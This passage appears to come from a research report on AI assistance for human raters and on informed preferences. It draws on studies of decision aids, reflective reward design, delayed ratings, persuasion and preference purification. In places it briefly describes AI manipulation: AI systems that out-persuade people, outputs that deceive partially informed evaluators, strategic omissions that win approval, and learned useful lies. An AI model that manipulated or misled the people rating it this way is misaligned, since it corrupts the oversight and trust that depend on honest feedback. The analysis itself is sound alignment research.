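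Patients also disagree about what they need to know. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to hear about the operation's short-term effects on their activities, but only 62% wanted the technical details. In another study, women disagreed about whether a breast screening program should tell them about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A researcher who tests all of them on overdiagnosis has decided that an informed choice must take it into account, whatever the women think. On Rosati's view, a woman's own opinion about whether her choice should take overdiagnosis into account helps determine whether her better-informed preference has any authority over her.

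Regret comes closest to measuring later endorsement, and the decision aids made no clear difference to it. Across 22 trials, patients who had used one scored 1.23 points lower on average, with a margin of error that included zero. This is weak evidence about the quality of their choices, because a patient who has knee surgery doesn't find out how her knee would have felt without it. People may also come to like whatever they chose. Still, these trials don't support the expectation that informed patients will look back on their decisions more happily.

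### Asking patients what matters to them

Some decision aids give patients information and also ask them to work through their priorities, for instance by ranking outcomes or dividing points among them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 studies that compared these exercises, known as *explicit values clarification*, with no exercise or with simply encouraging people to think about what mattered. The exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their own stated values by four percentage points. The effect is small but probably real, since the margin of error runs from two to six points.

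*Multicriteria decision analysis* did best. Patients say how much they care about each feature of a treatment, such as pain or recovery time, and a model calculates which option fits their answers. Part of the method's advantage may come from how researchers measure success, since they also have to compare a patient's answers with the options to tell whether she chose in line with her values. If she simply follows the model's recommendation, she is likely to score well, even if her answers were guesses.

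A trial by Kennedy and colleagues, which Witteman and colleagues include, suggests that asking people what matters to them can change their choices when information alone does not. The trial involved 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding. Information alone did not change which treatments they chose, but women who also discussed their priorities were less likely to have a more invasive treatment and were more satisfied. The discussion may have helped them apply preferences they already had or led them to form new ones, and the difference in their choices is consistent with either explanation.

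### AI help for people who judge AI output

Leike's example of AI critiques helping people find 50% more flaws comes from a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which people examined summaries. In 2024 OpenAI tried a similar method on computer code. Reviewers with an AI critic wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without one, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did alone. Contractors had deliberately inserted some of the bugs, so the experimenters knew about those in advance.

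In their 2025 work on fact-checking, Jain and colleagues also found that the kind of help matters. Evaluators relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence. This matters for any developer who wants the user's own judgment rather than a copy of the assistant's, because users who see only a confident verdict have little to judge it by except the assistant's reputation, while those who read the evidence can still disagree with the assistant.

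In the code and fact-checking experiments, success mainly meant getting the facts right. The results are good evidence for using AI help on such tasks, and the legal contract is a similar case. They don't carry over directly to novels, because nobody can know the right verdict on Mira's drafts in advance, as the contractors knew which bugs they had inserted.

### Working out what "respectful" means

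Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied a judgment with no answer key. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a computer agent was behaving respectfully. The agent was a blue figure on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. It earned points for picking apples and none for collecting garbage. Few of the participants can have had settled views about respect among fruit pickers on a grid, so Blair and colleagues built a system to help them form some:

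1. The participant watches several examples of the agent's behavior, chosen to differ from each other, and explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the participant is judging by and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant responds to these suggestions and can go back to the start if they have changed their mind.
4. The system asks about an example that it finds especially hard to classify.
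5. The participant labels 50 examples, and a reward model that has access to the whole conversation tries to predict the labels.

The predictions were right 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective conversation was right 59% of the time. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid hurting someone. The reflective version was right 65% of the time and the other version 53%, though the size of this gap is very uncertain with so few people. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels did better than either version for the car, at 79%, but reached only 59% for the orchard.

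The 21 participants used 12 different features between them to judge respect. One looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while others combined up to seven features. Only two participants used the same set. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions led them to revise their definition, although at least one kept the original.

The reward model was therefore predicting labels that people gave *after* the conversation, by standards the conversation had sometimes changed. For example, a participant might start out thinking that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system asks whether it also matters if the agent clears garbage before picking apples, and she likes the idea and labels the examples accordingly. The system then predicts her labels well, partly because it suggested the standard she is using. The comparison version has no record of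 this conversation, so it will do worse on the same labels even if it captured her original view perfectly.

Blair and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They report that reflection helped even when participants held fixed opinions, and only one of the nine people in the car study went back to revise their first answers. Participants may simply have told the reflective system more about what they thought. Collecting some labels before the conversation would help separate the two explanations. If the reflective version also predicted those labels better, it would have learned something about the standard people already held.

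A participant who adopted the idea about garbage is in much the same position as Tomas when he decided to have tables in his bakery. Blair and colleagues say that people in this process construct their preferences rather than reveal them. A developer who accepts that description cannot also treat the labels as measuring what she had meant all along.

### Ratings two days later

Evaluators usually judge an output as soon as they have read it, before anyone has used it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their ordinary conversations with AI systems and rate them again later. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted participants for a rating after conversations on topics such as travel or homework. When a participant later opened an email that seemed to concern the same matter, such as a hotel booking, the extension showed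 them the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average.

| Rating | Raised later | Lowered later | Average change (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

The answers looked somewhat worse on every measure the second time, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed, at least one of five independent tests would still give a p-value that low about a fifth of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat the numbers as exploratory, and the interviews are more informative.

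One participant passed on an AI system's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Learning this lowered her trust, and few people would doubt that her second rating was the better one. Another participant followed an AI-written recipe, needed a video to make sense of it, and found that it made less food than expected. This participant's later judgment also drew on evidence that was not available when the recipe appeared.

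The same person also became warier of AI praise because the study's questions kept prompting them to think about it. Railton expected this disturbance from asking people to reflect. Participants also had help with the second rating, because the extension showed them the original conversation and a summary of what they had done since. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one. It seems safe to prefer it when someone has tried the recipe, but less safe when they have only answered the same questions repeatedly.

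### Which advisor people choose

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines what people want from an AI advisor when a question has no agreed answer. The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant's answers ranked caring for others above achievement, the researchers counted going to the party as the choice her values favored.

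She then read replies from three AI advisors. One told her to go because being there shows that she cares about her friend. Another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because looking after a friendship includes not overextending herself. Participants most often wanted to consult the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other option. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and their supposed decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision.

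The researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what she would do. A woman who cares deeply about her friends might still want to stay at home and work, in which case the third advisor was agreeing with her. So the results don't establish that people welcome being corrected as long as the correction appeals to something they care about. That finding would help the developer, because such people would be granting some authority to a judgment that differs from their own. The researchers also recorded only which advisor people chose, so we don't know whether anyone reconsidered a decision after reading the replies.

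The preference faded when participants chose advisors for new tasks without first seeing what the advisors would recommend. Participants also refused all three advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. For drafts, people whose answers clearly favored one value over its rival refused most often, 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those whose values were most evenly balanced. Perhaps people who know what they care about see less need for someone else to write for them.

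Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the US about a standard closer to the philosophers' idea of an informed self. In questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, participants rated how much they wanted an AI system to decide "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information". More than a quarter called this essential, and roughly another quarter called it very desirable. Participants wanted it more when the stakes were high.

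Unlike Mira's change of mind, these answers cannot have been influenced by a liking for the better-informed self's decision, because people gave them before they knew what it would be. They are some evidence that many people would grant authority to their informed judgment, as Rosati's condition requires. The evidence is limited because nobody in the survey faced a case in which the system overruled them. An AI system that decides as people would with more time is harder to accept when it gives the kidney to the patient they didn't choose.

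The survey also asked people to choose between equally accurate kinds of AI system. In five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas and bail decisions, a clear majority preferred one that reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". That phrase doesn't refer to a better-informed version of the participant. Someone could prefer such a system because they think thoughtful people in general make good bail decisions, whatever they themselves would conclude with more information.

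### Persuasion and an experiment worth running

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donors' new preferences were strong enough to act on. But a donor may have learned that a charity does excellent work, or she may have felt guilty, and the size of her donation doesn't show which. Even true evidence can mislead when someone else selects it.

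Measuring an assistant's help by how often evaluators change their verdicts, or by how sure they feel afterwards, is a problem because a skilled persuader would do well on both measures. Researchers who study decision aids can partly guard against this by testing what patients know. If patients changed their choices and also understood the risks much better, learning is at least a plausible explanation. This check isn't possible when the record contains only a preference, such as "B over A".

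None of these studies tested whether a few true remarks bring a person's verdict on something like a novel closer to the one she would give if she knew far more. To test this directly, an experimenter could ask several hundred readers to skim Mira's two drafts, say what they want from a fantasy novel, and pick a draft. Each reader would then hear four true remarks chosen by one of two assistants, and pick again. Finally, all of them would read both drafts carefully, hear everything both assistants had to say, and pick a third time. If the remarks help as the developer assumes, readers' second choices should agree with their third more often than their first choices do.

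Some readers would have to skip the second choice, because people like to appear consistent and might stick to an answer just because they had given it. By the end, the two assistants would have given both groups the same information in different orders, so a large difference between the groups' final choices would suggest that the order matters, which is what Railton worried about. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether their final choices last.

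The readers' first answers would matter as much as their last. Suppose one reader first wrote that she wanted something cheerful for a long flight, but after hearing everything chose the draft in which the heroine dies. She might be glad of the choice for years, but she would have given up her original plan, as Tomas would if the early mornings put him off baking.

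## Which improvements an assistant can make to a user's judgment

A reader might ask an assistant for a cheerful story and then choose a draft in which the heroine dies. She may have learned that the cheerful draft was badly written, or she may have come to care less about cheerfulness. The assistant could cause either change by making true remarks, and a developer who records only her choice will not know which one happened.

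### Two routes to the same verdict

Suppose Mira judges a draft by its consistency and its originality. She scores each out of 10, and gives consistency a weight of 0.6 and originality a weight of 0.4. She believes that A scores 8 and 6, and that B scores 6 and 7, so A wins:

> A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2
>
> B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4

A's chapters contradict each other, and Mira would give it only 5 for consistency if she knew. One assistant tells her about the contradictions. Another doesn't mention them and instead talks about how alike most fantasy novels are until her weights shift to 0.2 and 0.8.

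| | Weights (consistency, originality) | Her scores for A | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 0.6, 0.4 | 8 and 6 | 7.2 | 6.4 | A |
| After the correction | 0.6, 0.4 | 5 and 6 | 5.4 | 6.4 | B |
| After the talk about originality | 0.2, 0.8 | 8 and 6 | 6.4 | 6.8 | B |

Both conversations give the developer the same training example, the two drafts and the label "B". A reward model therefore learns the same thing from both, even though they can imply different choices for the next book. Suppose draft C scores 9 for consistency and 5 for originality, and draft D scores 5 and 8. C wins 7.4 to 6.2 under Mira's old weights, but D wins 7.4 to 5.8 under her new ones.

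More comparisons might not help. If the second assistant talks about originality before every verdict, the reward model will gradually learn weights close to 0.2 and 0.8. It will then predict Mira's assisted verdicts very well, but the data will contain no evidence that she used to care most about consistency.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes a related problem, in which people compare an AI system's behavior after seeing only part of it. Its results on recovering what those people value require the learning system to know how they form beliefs from what they see. Even with that knowledge, recovery fails badly in some cases. Similarly, a system could work out Mira's weights from her verdicts only if it knew that she believed A was consistent when she gave them.

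### Eight kinds of help

The classification below is original to this report. It sorts help by what it changes and describes when each kind leaves the user judging by her own standard, meaning the aims, criteria and weights she had before the help, even if she had never stated them.

| Kind of help | It serves the user's own standard if | What it can bring in unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting false beliefs about the output | she already cares about the thing she was wrong about | a view of which facts matter |
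| Drawing out consequences | they affect aims she has | a decision about how far ahead to look |
| Removing inconsistency | she accepts the rule she broke and chooses what to give up | someone else's choice of which judgment was the mistake |
| Giving time and calm | she trusts her calm judgment on this question | the idea that feelings only get in the way |
| Making an outcome vivid | it corrects her forecast of what the outcome will be like | extra weight for whatever is easy to picture |
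| Adding options or criteria | the option meets her request, or the criterion follows from an aim she has | a new aim |
| Bringing in other people's standpoints | she is already choosing partly for those people | a view of whose interests count, and how much |
| Changing taste or values | she asked for the change | the assumption that the later taste is better |

Philosophers would dispute several of these verdicts, and one ordinary request shows where. Elif asks an AI system to plan a week's vacation for herself and her father, who is 78 and walks with a stick. The system proposes either a hotel by the sea or a cottage in the mountains, and Elif prefers the hotel.

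### Facts and consequences

Elif has assumed that the hotel has an elevator. When the assistant tells her it doesn't, she switches to the cottage. She wanted somewhere her father could manage, so the correction helps her apply a standard she already had. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives another clear case, from business. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to buy from the cheapest supplier. If we grant that customers would rather pay less, the prices determine which tariff they should have chosen, whatever they thought at the time.

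Now suppose the assistant mentions that the hotel's owner is in a dispute with a union. This is also a fact about the hotel, but Elif had no belief about it to correct. If she avoids companies that treat their staff badly, the remark helps her do so. If she has never thought about it, the assistant has suggested a reason as well as supplied a fact. Sobel could still count the remark as informing her, because his informed chooser understands accurately what her options are like, and the dispute is arguably part of what the hotel is like.

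An assistant can draw out the consequences of an output without adding any information about it. Suppose Elif and her father are traveling to a cottage on three trains, with eight minutes for each change. Elif has read the timetable and knows how fast her father walks, but she hasn't considered these facts together. The assistant points out that they will probably miss a connection and arrive after midnight. Elif could have worked this out herself, and she clearly cares about it.

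The assistant could go further and predict that a late arrival will make her father grumpy, that they will quarrel, and that he will refuse to travel with her again. Each prediction is less certain than the one before and depends more on the assistant's idea of what is worth worrying about. Sidgwick's perfect forecast would include the quarrel if it were going to happen, while Brandt would include it only as far as the available evidence supports the prediction.

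A person's rules have consequences too. If Elif says she won't book anywhere with steps, the assistant might show her that this excludes every hotel in her father's favorite town. The inference is correct, but she learns from it only that she can't both keep her rule and book a hotel there.

### Removing inconsistency

Suppose Elif picks a cottage over a hotel when the assistant asks her to choose, but says she would pay more for the hotel when it asks what each is worth to her. Economists call this a preference reversal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply to a critic, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), notes that neither way of asking is obviously biased. If Elif wants her answers to agree, she has to change one of them, but the conflict doesn't show which.

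Behavioral economists, who study how people's choices depart from the standard model of rational choice, often face this problem. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and could sell it back for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although both groups could go home with the same things. Being told that one owns a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

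A common response to inconsistent choices is *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats the inconsistencies as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on if nothing had distorted their reasoning, and measures the person's welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. For Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the approach popular, a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager has to put something there, so she might as well choose the arrangement that leads customers to what they would pick if they were reasoning well.

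One version of purification fits Mira's case closely. In a model by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a rational consumer gives each feature of a product a constant weight, while a real consumer gives extra weight to features that stand out. With enough data on the consumer's choices, an economist can infer the constant weights. If the model is right about Mira, her true weights could be 0.6 and 0.4, which the talk about originality distorted. Or perhaps she had just finished a muddled thriller, which made consistency stand out, and the talk restored her true weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The model assumes that one of these explanations is correct.

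### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues deny that there has to be a correct story. They argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. No economist believes this literally. Their objection is that purification works only if everyone could reach consistent preferences once their errors were removed, and nobody has described the reasoning that would produce those preferences. The effect of attention on the weight people give each feature is enough to explain why they choose differently when different features stand out. Calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* adds that responding to context is part of how people decide, so it seems incoherent to look for the preferences that would remain without it.

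Infante and colleagues test the idea on an imaginary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but suppose these facts do not settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices could therefore depend on which food is in front as much as Joe's do, even though his reasoning is flawless.

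Hausman replied that purification does not require an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is enough to show that he would really rather have the fruit. Infante and colleagues responded with a version of the story in which Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror and thinks about his waistline, but if he had been unable to afford cake at the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which of these is the real Joe may not help, since his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

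A defender can drop the claim that a hidden reasoning process produces a person's purified preferences, and instead define them as the preferences of a version of the person whose attitudes are consistent and otherwise as close as possible to the actual ones. This avoids the inner agent but often leaves more than one answer. Elif could become consistent by choosing the hotel or by offering to pay more for the cottage, and neither change is obviously smaller. Choosing between them requires something besides consistency, such as evidence about which place would be better for her.

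### What people do when shown a conflict

The statistician Leonard Savage once removed an inconsistency in his own preferences, and Infante and colleagues examine how he did it. It came up when he considered two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
2. an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

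Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Many people share these preferences, but together they break a rule of his own theory of rational choice. To see why, he imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so they give him no reason to prefer either option. In both choices, one option pays $500,000 on all of tickets 1 to 11, and the other pays $2,500,000 on ten of them and nothing on one. Savage decided that he would rather have the sure $500,000, so he reversed his second preference, and it seemed to him that he had corrected an error.

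This is close to the best case of removing an inconsistency, because Savage accepted the rule, worked through the conflict himself, and decided which preference to give up. But Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his resolution was the only correct one. His preferences would have been just as consistent with the theory if he had kept the second and reversed the first.

Other people may not accept the rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider when their choices conflicted with those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Similarly, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) had 596 students reconsider imaginary retirement investments, and the students' new choices followed almost all the rules more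 closely.

Later work is less encouraging. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. Participants had wanted to follow the standard rules 85% of the time, compared with 10% for rules designed to be their opposites. But the reanalysis found robust evidence that they treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six standard rules, *transitivity* and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a new option should not change how someone ranks the old ones. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the remaining rules may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them, so people may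 keep a choice without having decided that it was right to break the rule.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the strange opposite rules had made the standard ones look better than they were. They left those rules out and let people revisit all their choices, including ones that broke no rule. Of the violations they could clearly interpret, about 70% were intentional, in that people kept the choice and ended up declining the rule. Only about 30% were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

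One pair of lotteries in the study shows why someone might break a rule on purpose. The first offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it looks strictly worse. However, the two pay out on different numbers. Someone who picks the first may win nothing on a number that would have paid €30 in the second, while someone who picks the second can never miss out by more than €21. A person who hates regret could reasonably prefer the second, although this was the only one of the four rules for which intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes.

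These experiments used gambles for money, and people may feel differently about conflicts in their taste in novels. Still, the results give an assistant a reason not to correct a user's inconsistencies without telling her. It can safely point out that she prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, since people seem to regard that as a mistake. But it shouldn't assume she will want every conflict removed, or guess which judgment she would give up.

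Sometimes a decision cannot wait for the user. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using survey answers in which the patient contradicted himself. They accept that the doctor might adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, which they call regularization, as long as nobody claims that the model describes preferences the patient already had. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, contrasts this with the claim to have removed a person's biases, and argues that the ideas of bias and true preference have no empirical grounding. A reward model also regularizes, because it gives each output a single score, which rules out circular rankings even when the user's own rankings are circular.

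### Time, calm and vividness

Daniel Kahneman read the critique of purification before it came out and disagreed with it. Sugden (2024) published their emails in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Kahneman wrote that people often prefer to answer questions under certain conditions, and that most would say they are more truly themselves when they are calm, have time to think, and see the question in a broad frame. For example, he had noticed that people who said they would not replace a lost theater ticket often changed their minds when he then asked whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard the questions in the opposite order said they would buy a ticket both times. He took this to mean that people trusted the broader question about money.

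On this view, the person decides which of their answers counts, not an economist. Kahneman admitted that people can't always do this. When they gave conflicting answers about a disease program, depending on whether he described it by lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was really theirs. Sugden doubted that people think about their true selves as consistently as Kahneman supposed, since they may prefer their calm judgment only while they are calm.

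Elif compares the two plans at eleven at night, just after quarreling with her father on the phone. She picks the hotel because their rooms would be on different floors. The assistant suggests sleeping on it, and in the morning she prefers the cottage, where they would share a kitchen. Harsanyi would count the morning preference, and she may well agree with him. But the quarrel may have reminded her of what happens whenever they share a kitchen for more than three days. If she is calm in the morning only because she has forgotten this again, her preference for the hotel was better informed.

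A field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe raises the same doubt. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. If the snack was also going to arrive in the late afternoon, the hungry workers may have had a more accurate idea of what they would want when it came, so hunger did not necessarily distort their judgment.

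Vividness has a similar weakness, because some outcomes are easier to show vividly than others. The assistant could show Elif a film of the view from the hotel terrace, which would correct her forecast if she had imagined a strip of water between two apartment blocks. It matters more to her that her father can manage the stairs without pain, but there is no equally striking film of that. Kahneman held that nothing in life is as important as it seems while one is thinking about it, so a film that makes Elif think about the sea may also lead her to give it too much weight.

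Hausman and Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from *shaping*, which uses flaws in people's decision-making to steer them towards an option. The film can do both at once. Sidgwick and Brandt would dispute caution about vividness, since both made vividness part of being informed. But Gibbard's civil servant might start taking bribes if he pictured the money clearly enough, which is a good reason for caution.

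### New options, new criteria and other people

The assistant might also find a guesthouse by a lake, with an elevator and a direct train. If Elif prefers it to both of the original plans, she has gained by her own standard, because she asked for a good vacation and not just the better of two plans. A new option is more worrying if she doesn't want it but it changes how she ranks the old ones. An overpriced resort at the top of the list might make the seaside hotel look cheap, and people tend to regard this kind of change as a mistake once they notice it. But the change can also have an innocent explanation. For example, she may have learned from a cheaper hotel on the same street that the seaside hotel charges too much.

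New criteria are harder to assess. Elif has not thought about the emissions from her flight until the assistant mentions them. If she has been trying to fly less, the remark is relevant to an aim she already has. If not, she has to decide whether emissions matter to her, much as Tomas had to decide about tables in his bakery. Williams would draw this distinction less sharply, because he thought deliberation and imagination can lead people from their existing motives to new ones. A philosopher who thinks everyone has a reason to reduce emissions would say the remark improved her judgment even if she had no such aim. That may be true, but her judgment would then have improved by a standard other than the one she brought to the decision.

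Elif's father would probably be bored in the cottage. She is planning the week for both of them, so an assistant that left out his point of view would be giving her poor help. Her task doesn't include the residents of the seaside town in the same way. Some can no longer afford to live there because of vacation rentals, while others pay their own rent by letting a room to tourists. An assistant can describe either group truthfully, and Elif may be moved by whichever it describes. Many moral philosophers would say that she should consider the residents whether or not she already cares about them. But how much their interests should count against her father's comfort is a moral question that a description of the town can't settle.

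### New tastes

An assistant could also spend a week showing Elif accurate films about mountain walking until she finds beaches dull. She would then choose the cottage sincerely and perhaps enjoy it, but it would be misleading to say that this was the vacation she had asked for.

Discovering a taste is different from acquiring one. Sobel would love pineapple the first time he tried it, so by trying it he would learn something about the tastes he already has. Griffin would have to train his palate before he enjoyed caviar, so his later love of it is little evidence of what he wants now. Most real cases are between these. Someone may dislike the first chapter of a slow novel and love the book by the fifth, and it can be hard to say whether the reader has changed or has found out what the book is like.

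Mill's test of competent judges would favor the trained taste if people who know both beaches and mountains well prefer the mountains. The classification favors it only if Elif asked to develop it, as people do when they sign up for a course on wine or opera. Even then, her agreement to learn about mountains doesn't cover every change of values that might come with the lessons.

### Mira's four remarks

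The assistant's remark about the contradiction is the easiest to classify. Mira already gave consistency most of the weight, but she wrongly believed that A's chapters fitted together. With A's score down to 5, B is ahead on both her criteria, so it would win whatever weights she used. As long as B has no hidden flaw, it is fair to say that she wanted B all along, since B was the better book by the standard she already had.

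The effect of the remark about the similar plot depends on what Mira means by originality. If she wants a story unlike other books, the remark corrects another false belief. If that lowers A's originality score from 6 to 3, A's total becomes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, which is below B's 6.4 even without the contradiction. But if she wants a story that is new *to her*, similarity to a book she has never read makes no difference, and A's score should stay at 6. And if, unlike in the numerical example, she had never thought about originality before, the assistant has given her a new criterion.

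The remark about the bereaved reader introduces another person's standpoint. If Mira wants the system to write novels that other people will enjoy, the remark also points out a consequence she cares about. If she is choosing a book for herself, the assistant is asking her to judge it on behalf of someone who will never read it. She may decide to do so out of kindness, but she would be making that decision during the conversation. If the assistant described the reader's grief in vivid detail, that may also have affected how much weight she gave it.

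The critics' opinion is the hardest to defend as help with Mira's own judgment, because the style hasn't changed since she enjoyed it. If she usually comes to agree with these critics when she rereads a book, their opinion is evidence of what she will think of A next year. Otherwise it gives her a new criterion, critical approval, or nudges her towards a new taste. A small nudge would be enough to change her ranking. Suppose the critics would give A's style 4 and B's style 8, and Mira adds style as a third criterion while keeping the other two in proportion. B then overtakes A once style has more than a sixth of the total weight, even if she never hears about the contradiction. Someone who accepts Mill's test would be less suspicious of the critics' influence, because critics have read far more novels than most people.

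So it can be true that Mira wanted B all along, that the conversation gave her a new want, and that she previously had no preference, because each description may fit a different remark. To find out which remarks changed her choice, the developer can have someone repair the contradiction, as with the crash in Ravi's game, and ask her to compare the repaired A with B. If only the contradiction moved her, she will go back to A, by 7.2 to 6.4. If her weights have shifted to 0.2 and 0.8, she will stay with B, by 6.8 to 6.4. Her answer also gives the reward model a second comparison, which, unlike the first, differs between the two cases. If she stays with B, the developer can ask which of the other remarks keeps her there and whether she wants the next book to take it into account.

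## Other standards for an assisted judgment

Suppose someone fixes the contradiction in draft A, and Mira still prefers B because she now thinks A's ending would hurt a bereaved reader. Her old standard didn't cover bereaved readers, and her informed preference reflects that concern only because the assistant raised it. To decide whether the assistant's remark should count, a developer needs either a standard from outside her preferences or one that Mira sets herself.

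### Holding the assistant to the facts

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should stop aligning AI to people's combined preferences. People say they want AI systems to be accurate and honest, but when they rate answers they tend to reward agreement, confidence and polish. Kazeev and Phan propose that AI systems aim for competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would test accuracy by comparing forecasts with events. They would judge a business plan by whether it produces a viable business, using a measure chosen in advance.

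One could try to assess accuracy through informed preferences by asking raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial improvement. The raters' existing opinions can distort their answers, and accuracy would still depend on what somebody prefers, even though Draft A contradicts itself regardless of what Mira prefers or would prefer if she were better informed.

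Their definition of honesty also rules out strategic omissions meant to win approval. An assistant that kept quiet about B's unfinished storyline because Mira seemed to like B would break this rule, even if everything it told her was true. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a fixed limit because a system optimized only for outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to take it. They forbid such lies whatever the benefit, but let the assistant choose its framing, emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would. That leaves it a lot of freedom, since a change of wording in the lung cancer experiment shifted many people's choices even though all the figures were accurate.

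The main difficulty is that Mira cannot use accuracy to decide how much originality or a stranger's grief should matter. Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal, and where the goal is in dispute, they treat the choice as a legitimate difference in values. They also want systems to learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences", which is also an informed preference. Even their case for the limits appeals to what people want from AI when they reflect, although developers can check a system's accuracy without asking anyone to reflect.

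### Making the user's life go better

A developer could settle more cases by asking which draft would be better for Mira. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* why aiming at wellbeing is attractive. An assistant that learns only from what people choose may satisfy their short-term wishes in ways that make their lives worse overall, especially if its developer makes money from keeping them entertained. An assistant that aimed at wellbeing might ask whether Mira herself had recently lost someone. It might also keep quiet about a contradiction she would never notice, if hearing about it would only spoil the book.

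But someone has to decide what is good for her, and Gabriel and colleagues ask who that should be and whether it is permissible to dismiss her own preferences as misguided. Developers also need something they can measure. One existing measure, the U-index, records the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. If the heroine's death makes Mira cry for an hour, that hour counts against the book, even if she thinks it was the best hour of her week. More obvious measures can also fail. In one study, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in how people rated their wellbeing, although researchers had expected health to be a strong indicator of wellbeing near the end of life.

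Good results can also hide a bad system. Gabriel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using deliberately worsened versions of a search engine succeeded as often as people using the original, because they learned to work around the faults. Mira might likewise learn to skim the dull chapters her system writes and still report that she enjoys its books.

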